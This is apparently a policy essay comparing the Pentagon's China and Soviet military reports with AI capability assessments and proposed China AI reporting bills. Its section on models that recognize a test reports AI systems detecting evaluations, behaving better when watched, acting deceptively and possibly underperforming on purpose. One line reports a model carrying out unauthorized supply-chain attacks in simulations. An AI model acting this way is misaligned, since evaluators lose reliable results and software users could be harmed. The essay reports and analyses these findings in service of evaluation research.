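Donnelly writes in The Bulwark that the Pentagon's Soviet series did much to rally Americans behind Ronald Reagan's military build-up. The Pentagon printed 36,000 copies of the first edition. The Soviet government responded with two booklets, aimed mostly at Western supporters of arms control and at the German public. This suggests that Soviet officials thought foreign readers were taking the series seriously.

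The order of events doesn't fit the claim very well. Reagan asked Congress for large increases in defense spending in March 1981, about six months before the first edition appeared. Public support for higher spending peaked around then and had dropped sharply by the end of 1982, more than a year after the Pentagon's book came out.

The Pentagon then began to publish the series in March or April, when Congress was working on the budget. It released the second edition in 1983, while Reagan was seeking defense budget growth of about 10 percent above inflation, and Congress settled on about 5 percent. Defense budgets peaked in fiscal year 1985 and fell, adjusted for inflation, for the rest of the decade, although a new edition came out every year. The series may have limited the cuts, but it didn't prevent them, and deficits probably mattered more to Congress than the reports did.

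Critics accused the Pentagon of inflating the threat. They objected that the early editions showed Soviet weapons without the American and allied forces that faced them, and that counts and paintings hid poor training, bad maintenance and unreliable equipment. The journalist Andrew Cockburn made the second argument in *The Threat* (1983), drawing partly on interviews with former Soviet soldiers. Later in the decade Tom Gervasi, a writer on the arms trade, republished the Pentagon's text with annotations disputing it.

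Defenders replied that the build-up was real and the public had a right to know about it. They saw the paintings as a way to share secret intelligence with taxpayers. Later editions included comparisons with Western forces. After the Cold War, defenders gained another argument when a Russian minister said that the Soviet nuclear stockpile had been much larger than Western governments believed. However, the laser at Sary Shagan had been far weaker than it looked in the painting.

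The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The defenders were mostly right that the Soviet Union had a huge number of weapons. The critics' better point was that a book can contain accurate counts and still mislead readers if it leaves out the forces opposing the Soviets and the condition of the equipment.

### Whom the China report serves

Skeptics make a similar complaint about the China report, that the Pentagon describes the threat and also asks for the money to meet it. Section 1202 requires an account of China's forces but not a comparison with American forces. Congress requests that comparison in a different report. People who already want a larger budget can therefore quote alarming figures without the context that might make them less alarming.

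The best evidence for the skeptics comes from Donnelly, one of the report's founders. His account suggests that higher military spending was part of the report's purpose from the start. He writes that House Republicans, frustrated by years of defense cuts, "copied the Reagan playbook" when they called for the report. The Clinton administration, which was trying to bring China into the World Trade Organization, threatened to veto the defense act, and the Senate hesitated. Donnelly credits Representative Tillie Fowler, a Florida Republican, with keeping Congress from giving in.

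Donnelly complained in December 2024 that decades of reports on China had brought no reinvestment like Reagan's. She considers their sober tone an analytical strength but thinks it may have limited their political effect. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq explain much more of the enormous growth in American defense budgets after 2001 than the China report does.

Spending has since risen further, and the House passed a $1.15 trillion defense bill in July 2026. The latest edition of the report, published before that vote, was one of the shortest in years, and its preface described relations with China as unusually good. The largest increases coincided with this edition, which suggests that the report is not an effective tool for raising budgets.

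The report's content doesn't consistently favor higher spending either. In 2020 the Pentagon forecast far fewer warheads than China went on to build. In 2025 it lowered the upper end of its estimate of Chinese military spending by $73 billion, and it has written at growing length about corruption in China's forces. A department trying to exaggerate the threat would have avoided all three. The skeptics are more persuasive about how some readers use the report than about how the Pentagon writes it.

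Beijing rejects the report almost every year. Chinese spokesmen typically accuse the Pentagon of Cold War thinking and of inventing a "China threat" to justify American military dominance. They say that China has a defensive military policy, has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and keeps its arsenal at the minimum its security requires. They also point out that the United States has many more warheads.

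The last point is correct, but it doesn't rebut the Pentagon's claim that China's stockpile is growing quickly. China could refute a bad estimate by publishing the true number. Its refusal makes the Pentagon's figures more influential, because journalists and foreign governments have few others to use. But secrecy doesn't prove aggressive plans, since a country with a small arsenal may hide its size so that an enemy can't be sure of destroying it.

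### Publishing the report with the budget

Estep, the former Pentagon official, calls the report the most authoritative public evaluation of China's military but thinks it matters less than it could. In recent years, it has often appeared more than six months apart from the administration's defense budget request, which usually comes out in the spring. He wants the two released together so that members of Congress can check whether the budget addresses the threats in the report. He doesn't want the report to recommend how much to spend.

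He also proposes more frequent public updates between editions, produced using AI and open sources such as commercial satellite images. Other departments, including Agriculture, Transportation, Commerce and the Treasury, would publish their own accounts of Chinese coercion at the same time as the budget. Congress would have to rewrite the 1999 law and provide more resources.

Existing law comes close to what Estep wants. The China report is due on January 31 and the president's budget by the first Monday in February, so members would receive them within about a week of each other if both were on time. Much of the actual gap comes from the Pentagon delivering its report most of a year late, and a new deadline in the same clause would have no more force than the old one. Congress could enforce the deadline by withholding some money until the report arrives, as it did with the Army's plan for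 its M113 vehicles.

Frequent updates would help with stale information, but they would add work for an office that already delivers late. They would also need fixed definitions so that readers could compare the numbers from one update to the next. The reports from other departments would run into a problem GAO has been describing since 1980, which is that Congress asks for more reports than it can keep track of.

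Joint publication also exposes a report to political attack. The Pentagon released *Soviet Military Power* during the budget season for six years, which made it easy for critics to dismiss the series as advertising. A China report released on the same day as a request for more than a trillion dollars would invite the same suspicion, even if its figures were all sound. If the Pentagon met its January deadline, the report would usually come out weeks before the budget request, which tends to appear in the spring, and members would have time to read it before the budget debate began.

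## How existing AI assessments have coped with fast change

A navy changes slowly enough that the Pentagon could report the same ship total two years in a row and still be roughly right. AI models change much faster, and each new generation makes some of the existing tests too easy. AI assessors have responded by publishing smaller updates between full reports. They have also learned to link old tests to new ones, so that a series can continue after a test becomes too easy.

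### Who assesses AI, and how often

Five recurring assessments take different approaches. The International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, reviews research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models itself and reports on trends. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates individual models. Stanford University's AI Index collects data on the whole field, and the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment covers AI among many other subjects.

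| Assessment | Author | Interval | Access to models | Handling of outdated measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, advised by nominees of governments | Yearly, with interim updates since October 2025 | Reviews published evidence | Experts choose the evidence afresh |
| Frontier AI Trends Report | UK AISI | First edition in December 2025, with single evaluations in between | Tests models directly | Adds new evaluations between editions |
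| CAISI evaluations | NIST | Irregular, after notable releases | Tests models directly | Combines several tests on one scale |
| AI Index | Stanford University | Yearly | Mostly collects other people's results | Adds newer tests as old ones become too easy |
| Annual threat assessment | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Yearly | Draws on intelligence | Makes judgments in prose, without a series of scores |

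More than 100 experts contributed to the second international report, published in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these experts had full discretion over its content. The Pentagon has much less freedom with the China report, which must follow a statutory checklist. The experts can drop a topic that no longer matters, but they are also free to stop reporting a useful figure.

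The International AI Safety Report's leaders decided within a year that one edition a year was too slow. When the first edition appeared in January 2025, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new. By October, millions of people used them every day. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the leaders announced the first of their interim "Key Updates" because the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". They kept the annual edition and timed it better than the Pentagon has timed the China report. They released the 2026 edition on February 3 to inform an AI summit in India later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

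Before the UK's AISI published its first trends report, it mostly shared its test results with other parts of government and with AI companies, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It had begun testing in November 2023 and had evaluated more than 30 advanced models by the time the report came out. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the areas the report covers, including cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior and the safeguards on models.

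AISI doesn't wait for the next trends report when it has something to publish. In September 2026, for example, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.)

CAISI publishes evaluations of individual models. In 2026 it evaluated several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Their developers had released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power could run them. The Pentagon has never had comparable access to a Chinese submarine. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI plotted the most capable American and Chinese models over time on one scale. CAISI works with American developers at the president's direction, so it isn't a disinterested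 judge of their Chinese rivals, but outside researchers can download the same Chinese models and repeat many of the tests.

The center's name has changed more than its methods. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI. In its newest notices, NIST calls it "CAISSI" and writes of "super intelligence". Searching for its evaluations under only one of these names could miss part of the series.

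Stanford's AI Index is the broadest of the five, and it shows how quickly a measure can become outdated. According to its 2025 edition, the best AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, in 2023 and 71.7 percent a year later. An annual publication can record a jump that large but can't give readers much warning of it.

The intelligence community's threat assessment devoted far more space to AI in 2026 than in 2024 or 2025. The increase is good evidence of rising concern, but it is little help in measuring how much AI improved, because the assessment consists of written judgments, which readers can't plot from year to year. The assessment's main advantage is that it is published with little delay.

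### Saturation and how researchers link tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. It saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Researchers can distinguish the best models again by switching to a harder benchmark, but they can't compare the new scores directly with the old ones, because 40 percent on the new test may be a better result than 95 percent on the old one.

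Researchers repair the break with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Schools use it to compare students who sat different exams. In its simplest form, it gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, both on the same scale:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. The chance approaches 100 percent as ability rises further above difficulty and zero as it falls further below, but never reaches either. The table applies the formula to three models and two tests.

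| Model's ability | Old test, difficulty 0 | New test, difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

The step from ability 3 to ability 5 is as large as the step from 1 to 3. The step from 3 to 5 adds 46 percentage points on the new test but only 4 on the old one, so a reader who saw only the old test's scores would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

Researchers don't know a new test's difficulty in advance, so they work it out from models that took both the old test and the new one. Suppose a model scores 95 percent on the old test and 27 percent on the new one. By the formula, its ability is 3 units above the old test's difficulty and 1 unit below the new test's, so the new test is 4 units harder. If a later model takes only the new test and scores 73 percent, its ability is 1 unit above the new test's difficulty and therefore 5 units above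 the old test's. Researchers can then compare it with a model from years earlier that took only the old test.

A misleading score from a model that took both tests can distort the link between them. Suppose the model had practiced on questions very like the new ones and scored 50 percent instead of 27. Researchers would put the new test's difficulty at 3 instead of 4, and every model that had taken only the new test would appear one unit less able than it is. Researchers use many linking models for this reason, and a testing body should likewise keep running an old test for a while after it introduces a replacement.

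Scores near the ceiling are also fragile because a small change in score there implies a large change in ability. Going from 98 to 99 percent implies an increase in ability of 0.7 units, while going from 72 to 73 percent implies an increase of only 0.05. A few badly written questions can therefore distort the comparison of two strong models.

Even expert-written tests contain such questions. Specialists wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) explains that a revision released on June 12, 2026, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Scores from before and after that date don't measure quite the same thing, but Epoch AI labeled the new version, counted the changes and kept a link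 to the old one.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies item response theory to many benchmarks at once. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind funded the study, which combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because they do little to link tests.

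The index adds a third quantity to the simple formula. Each benchmark has a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−slope × (ability − difficulty))

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI at the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. A model that improved from 140 to 150 points would be expected to rise from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, but from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope. News stories about the two tests would give very different impressions of the same improvement. A test with a steep slope separates similar models well but saturates sooner.

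The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI warns that it may revisit these anchors. Changing them would change every number in the index, much as rebaselining changed weapon cost figures. The order of the models and the relative sizes of the gaps between them would stay the same.

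Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by about 6 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch's data to the summer of 2026, at 162.5.

Epoch AI publishes a range with nearly every score on its index, and the ranges are wide for the top models. Claude Fable 5's range is 159.3 to 165.8, which equals more than five months of progress at the recent pace. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 scored within a point of Claude Fable 5, so a report could not use the index to name the most capable of the three.

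#### How the index's revisions changed earlier results

Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a new benchmark result for one model can slightly change the estimate for another whose own results haven't changed. The 2025 study found the single set of values that best fitted the data, but Epoch AI now uses Bayesian modeling, which gives a range of plausible values for each model.

Readers can check how much difference these changes made. The 2025 study used a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Rescaling it so that the two models score 130 and 150 makes the old and new estimates comparable.

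| Model | 2025 estimate, converted | 2026 index | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 120.2 | 119.5 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 | +1.2 |
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 | −1.7 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 | +2.3 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 | +0.4 |

The conversion is approximate, because the older figures are rounded and some of them apply to a particular setting of the model. Still, the 15 models that appear in both lists, apart from the two anchors, each moved by 2.5 points or less. o1 and Claude Opus 4 switched places, but their scores were always too close for the order to mean much. The earlier scores therefore changed little despite a new method and many new results. Nobody outside the Pentagon could make a similar check on its two estimates of Chinese military spending.

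The 2025 study also included a testable forecast, with a quantity and a date. Ho, Denain and colleagues expected the best models to keep improving by 0.55 units a year on the study's scale, or about 13 points on the current index. At that pace, starting from GPT-5, the best model would have scored about 161 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5. Ten months is a short test of a forecast that runs to October 2028.

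#### What a single number leaves out

The index gives each model one number for general ability, which Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge can't fully capture what a model can do. They found that some Claude models did better on a software test than their overall ability predicted and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. An official who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack needs a score for that skill, because a highly specialized model could be dangerous in its own field and still rank low overall.

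Developers can also train their models to score high on well-known benchmarks, which raises the index without a matching gain in usefulness. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so the index may understate the American lead. Epoch AI partly guards against the problem by running some tests itself and reporting the results whether they are good or bad.

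### METR's measure of task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a model tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and finds the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. It calls this length the model's "time horizon." METR measures length by how long a skilled person takes to do the task, so a model with a two-hour time horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

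The formula is a close relative of the one above. In METR (2026), a technical note on the measure's weaknesses, it appears as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−slope × (log of the model's horizon − log of the task's length))

METR uses the log of the horizon in place of ability and the log of the task's length in place of difficulty. It can pay people to do the tasks, so it doesn't need to infer difficulty from other models' scores. Readers also find hours much easier to understand than index points.

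Human completion times are rough, however. METR estimates that a single person's time is usually within a factor of three of the true length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time, usually to within a factor of four. The instructions also assume someone who is new to the work, so an experienced employee might do the same job much faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a dated log of changes and two versions of the series. METR began the first in March 2025 and introduced the second, which uses the same method with a larger set of tasks, in January 2026. METR also publishes its analysis code and data, so other researchers can recalculate the results when they disagree with one of METR's choices.

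#### A mistake that exaggerated progress

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected an error in how it fitted a curve to each model's results. The method included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50 percent line at a longer task, which made the model look more capable. For a weak model, the effect was usually the opposite. The error therefore made the gap between old and new models look larger than it was.

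The correction cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less. This was an unusual kind of metric drift, because the formula stayed the same while its bias changed as the models improved. A careful check of the method on the weaker models of 2023 might have found no serious problem.

#### When the tasks run out

METR's main problem is a shortage of long tasks. Its suite has about 230 tasks, which range from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, described even the expanded suite as "nearly saturated".

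METR's estimates become less precise as models approach the limit of its task suite. Understanding AI reported that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Horizons had been doubling roughly every five months, so that range covers about a year and a half of progress.

METR also tried several reasonable changes to its own method, to see how much the 12-hour estimate depended on them:

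- It removed the tasks whose text was public, about 15 percent of the suite, and the horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few research tasks at which the model excelled. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- It capped the length of every task at 8 hours, in case the longest estimates were too high. This lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15 percent.
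- It changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell to 9 hours.

The last result is odd because better performance led to a lower score. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures made the curve slope more gently, so it reached 50 percent at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve was steeper and reached 50 percent at a shorter one. If the test had included plenty of long tasks, the data would have established that point more firmly, and a few failures on easy tasks would have mattered much less.

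In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As of August, its log showed no new estimates since the warning. One of the clearest series on AI progress had stopped tracking the best models at about the point when its results mattered most. METR deserves credit for putting the warning on the chart itself, where people who copy the number will see it.

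Epoch AI's index has lasted longer because it can add any new benchmark that enough models have attempted. The two measures have agreed fairly well. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. As with the outside estimates of China's warheads, this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rely heavily on the kinds of software and technical problems on which developers work hardest to improve their models.

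### High scores and unreliable models

Testing an AI model is less repeatable than counting ships. A model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong when asked again, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Most benchmark scores average over this variation, so a reader can't tell whether a model that scores 90 percent always fails the same tenth of the questions or fails different questions on different runs.

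Google researchers designed a test to expose the difference. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models. They then calculated how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would be right on all 16 tries at a group, four for each question.

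| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on single tries but averaged 86 percent when the test required consistency. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29 points behind on consistency.

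Some fall is inevitable, because 16 successes in a row are harder than one. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8 percent chance of answering correctly on each try, it would get all 16 right only about 70 percent of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it failed almost every time. A user can learn to avoid such errors. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

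These figures would be a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed during the design of the test, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. Four people who answered one question from each group without help averaged 91 percent, below the best models' scores on single tries, but the researchers didn't measure how consistent people were. Part of the gap exists because the researchers counted a refusal to answer as a failure. Without refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored about 67 percent on consistency instead of 63.

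Which number matters depends on the use. Someone who wants a model to process benefit claims unsupervised needs to know how often it is right on every attempt. Someone worried about attackers using a model to find software flaws needs to know how often it succeeds at least once, since an attacker can try again. On that second measure, nearly all of the 18 models scored 99 or 100 percent for groups of questions in the Google test. A single average is not very useful to either person. NIST similarly criticizes benchmark reports in general, saying they can mix up different notions of performance and fail to show how uncertain the results are.

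METR's measure has a similar gap. A 12-hour horizon means that a model should complete tasks of that length half the time. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon for succeeding 80 percent of the time was only a little over an hour. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could decide the result. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

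### Models that recognize a test

An AI model might behave differently when it is being tested. Tests often look artificial, and a model can detect this from the wording of a request or from details that don't fit a real workplace. Analysts who count ships from satellite pictures have to worry about what the owner hides, but not about the ship itself behaving differently while the satellite passes.

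Some research shows that AI systems may detect an evaluation and act deceptively to mislead the evaluators, according to *First key update*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the international report's October 2025 update. METR went further in its progress report a few months later, writing that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them and behave better when they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an early version of one leading new model had considered that it might be in an evaluation in nearly all of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

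A model can suspect that it is being tested without knowing it. If it suspected a test equally often during ordinary work, it couldn't use that suspicion to behave well only during tests. Evaluators therefore need to know how often a model has the same suspicion in real use, which is harder for an outside body to measure because it requires access to users' conversations or to the developer's monitoring.

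A model that suspects it is being tested can distort the results, especially in tests of behavior, such as whether it will break rules to finish a job. If it behaves well because it suspects a test, the result will be too reassuring. The result could also be too alarming, if the model breaks a rule because it has concluded that nothing in the simulation is real. Tests of ability are somewhat safer, since a model can't solve a hard problem merely by noticing that it is being tested. But it could deliberately underperform, and METR has improved its automated monitors partly to catch this.

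METR has proposed building simulations realistic enough that a model can't tell them from real work, though it isn't sure this is feasible. It is also looking at tools that check a model's internal activity or written reasoning for signs that it is thinking about being tested. Companies could also track and investigate harmful behavior in real use. That would avoid the artificial setting, but the companies would control much of the evidence, as the American command in Kabul did with the figures on Afghan forces.

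## The AI reports Congress has ordered or proposed, tested against the record

By early December 2026, Congress had ordered a one-time report on advanced AI from the Pentagon. It had not passed a more ambitious proposal for an annual report on China's AI, with a name similar to that of the China military power report. The Senate version's checklist has 72 lettered parts, compared with 34 in the military power report's list after 23 years of amendments.

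### What is already law

Congress used section 1535 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon. According to Fox News, the committee is to produce long-range forecasts and policy recommendations for advanced AI systems, including artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The Pentagon must send Congress one report on the subject by January 31, 2027, the same day the China military report is due.

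Because the AI report won't recur, nobody will have to revisit its forecasts. The Pentagon report's 2020 warhead forecast proved far too low, and readers could see this because later editions gave newer estimates. If the committee forecasts that AI could do most of a headquarters' planning by 2030, nobody will officially follow up unless Congress orders another report. Outsiders could still check the forecasts against events, but only if the committee includes quantities and dates.

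In section 1533 of the same act, Congress told the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing the AI models it uses. A common framework could help the department avoid a problem it had with the Militarily Critical Technologies List, whose working groups disagreed about what "critical" meant. The Pentagon also has good access to these models, since it can test them in the jobs it bought them for. But it has an interest in finding that its purchases work, and Congress created a separate test director for weapons for much the same reason. Even with an excellent framework, Congress would learn little about models the Pentagon doesn't use, including China's.

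### The China AI Power Report Act

The *China AI Power Report Act* (H.R. 6275, 2025) would require the Secretary of Commerce to report on China's advanced AI within 180 days of enactment and then annually for three years, for a total of four reports. James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on November 21, 2025, with one cosponsor from each party.

Moylan tried a faster route in June 2026 by filing nearly identical text as an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House doesn't seem to have voted on it, since it isn't in the list of floor amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, although one number is missing from that list.

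Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (S. 5382) on August 7, 2026. Their bill changes several of the House bill's provisions.

| | House bill, November 2025 | Senate bill, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Secretary of Commerce | Secretaries of Commerce and State |
| Recipients | Two committees | Seven committees |
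| Chip designers, chip factories and toolmakers covered | "Leading" ones | No such limit |
| Items that must be unclassified | Three | The same three, subject to protection of sources and methods |
| Briefing for Congress | None | Within 90 days of the report |
| Use of existing government work | No rule | Required where practicable |

Neither version sends the report to the armed services committees, which receive the China military report. The Senate version omits the word "leading," so it covers minor factories as well as major ones.

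As of early December 2026, neither chamber appeared to have passed its bill. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* (2026), lists only the Senate bill's introduction. Negotiators could still put the text in the final NDAA, but that act has faced obstacles this year. In July, senators voted 50 to 46 to open debate on their version, short of the 60 votes needed, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility to its version of the NDAA.

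The House did adopt a different AI reporting requirement in July, offered by Representative Pat Harrigan. His text as filed, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would create a group of analysts in the Pentagon's AI office to write classified assessments of rivals' military AI at least once a year. The Secretary of Defense would also report annually to the armed services committees, with the findings on China in a classified annex. The public would learn very little from these reports, though Congress might learn a great deal.

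### How well the checklist would last

Nine of the Senate bill's 16 components concern chips, the industry that makes them, computing power or export controls. Six cover research, funding, humanoid robots, applications, regulation and international standards. Only one is about AI models themselves, but it contains 14 questions about each model that the Secretaries consider most relevant to national security.

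If Congress passed the bill at the end of 2026, the four editions would be due in the middle of each year from 2027 through 2030. The table covers eight of the required items. The second and third columns are judgments, not part of the bill.

| Item | Would it stay meaningful until 2030? | Can the government observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters in each model | Hardly; it is already a weak measure | Yes for open-weight models, seldom for others |
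| Computing power used in training | Partly | Usually only as an estimate |
| Benchmark scores | Yes, if assessors link old tests to new ones | Yes, for any model they can run or use online |
| Help with cyberattacks, biology and AI research | Yes, though the tests will change | Mostly, by testing |
| AI chips produced | Yes, with a fixed unit | As an estimate |
| American-controlled chips diverted to China | Only if the list of controlled chips stays the same | Poorly |
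| Named companies | Most of them, probably | Yes |
| Share of the world's tokens | Doubtful | Hardly at all |

**Parameters** are the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The bill calls for only their total number, which is among the easiest items to report because anyone can count the parameters in an open-weight model. It is also among the least informative, because many models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 30 billion for each word may need no more computation per word than a model with 30 billion in total.

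**Training compute** is the number of calculations a developer used to train a model. Researchers often estimate it with a simple formula:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model processes. A model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time needs about 3.6 × 10^24 calculations to train on 20 trillion tokens. Assessors can find the number of parameters in a published model, but not the number of training tokens. If the developer doesn't disclose that number, and assessors assume 20 trillion when the true figure is 40 trillion, their estimate of the calculations will be half what it should be.

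The formula also misses distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a Chinese model's training compute understates what it took to create its abilities, because an American company did part of the work. The bill covers distillation in its research component, separately from the compute figures it would help to explain.

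The requirement for **benchmark scores** is less likely to become outdated, because the bill doesn't name any tests. A test named in 2026 might saturate long before the last edition. But leaving the tests unnamed also lets the Secretaries choose new ones every year, or the ones that suit them. Commerce has the expertise to make the results comparable, since its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already places Chinese and American models on one scale.

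**Dangerous abilities** are probably the most important item. The bill would require an evaluation of whether a model has advanced skills in cyberattacks, an advanced understanding of biology and viruses, and the ability to "substantially automate or accelerate" AI research. These questions will matter as much in 2030 as they do now. But the bill doesn't define "substantially" or provide a scale, so the answer could be "to some extent" four years in a row while the models improved enormously.

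**Chip production** needs a careful definition. Some of Huawei's AI processors combine two pieces of silicon in one package, so 200,000 processors could also be counted as 400,000 chips. New processors may also do several times the work of old ones. Total computing power would be a more consistent measure over time, and the bill already requires the chip specifications needed to calculate it.

**Diverted chips** are those that reach China despite American export controls. The bill would require a count of the "United States-controlled" chips diverted. If the United States lifted its controls on a chip, later shipments would no longer count as diversions, and the reported number could fall even if more of those chips reached China.

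The bill names 14 companies, from Huawei to the robot maker Unitree. Only Huawei and the chip designer Cambricon are listed with the words "or successor entities." The names are mostly examples, so Commerce could add new companies, but it would still have to cover the listed ones if they became unimportant. The component on models sensibly names no developers, since the leading ones may well change.

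**Token share** is the least realistic item. The report would have to give the number of tokens each model processed worldwide and its percentage of the global total. Open-weight models can run on private computers, and their owners don't report their use. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use was hard to track. The government can hardly measure such use worldwide if it can't do so at home.

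Even a perfect token count would be hard to interpret. Models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a reasoning model may produce thousands of them before giving a one-line answer, so a model's share could rise just because it uses more tokens per answer.

### The bill's safeguards

The bill allows for rapid change most obviously in its list of chip specifications, which includes "any future specification that becomes relevant". That item applies only to chips, though the Secretaries may also choose which models to assess based on any advanced capability they think relevant. Both provisions allow additions to the report, but neither allows the removal of items that are no longer useful. Commerce would still have to give Congress parameter counts in 2030. It wouldn't have to explain a new measure or publish it alongside the old one for a year.

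The requirement for trends could be more useful. For chip factories, memory, chipmaking equipment and design software, each edition must cover at least the previous five years. If each covered exactly five calendar years, the 2027 edition would cover 2022 to 2026 and the 2030 edition would cover 2025 to 2029, so all four editions would include 2025 and 2026. Readers would have four official estimates for each of those years, and any difference would have to come from better information or a new counting rule. The China military report has allowed such checks only occasionally, as with its two estimates of Chinese military spending in 2024. The bill requires no such trends for AI models or for China's total computing power, even though these change faster.

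The bill would also require forecasts that readers could check. Every edition would have to include the number of AI chips that leading Chinese companies produced in the year before the report and a projection for the year after it. (The bill has "proceeding", presumably a slip for "following".) If these figures cover calendar years, the 2027 edition would forecast production for 2028, and the 2029 edition would contain the result. Readers could check the 2028 edition's forecast in the same way in 2030. Readers would have no official figures for checking the last two forecasts, because the series would have ended.

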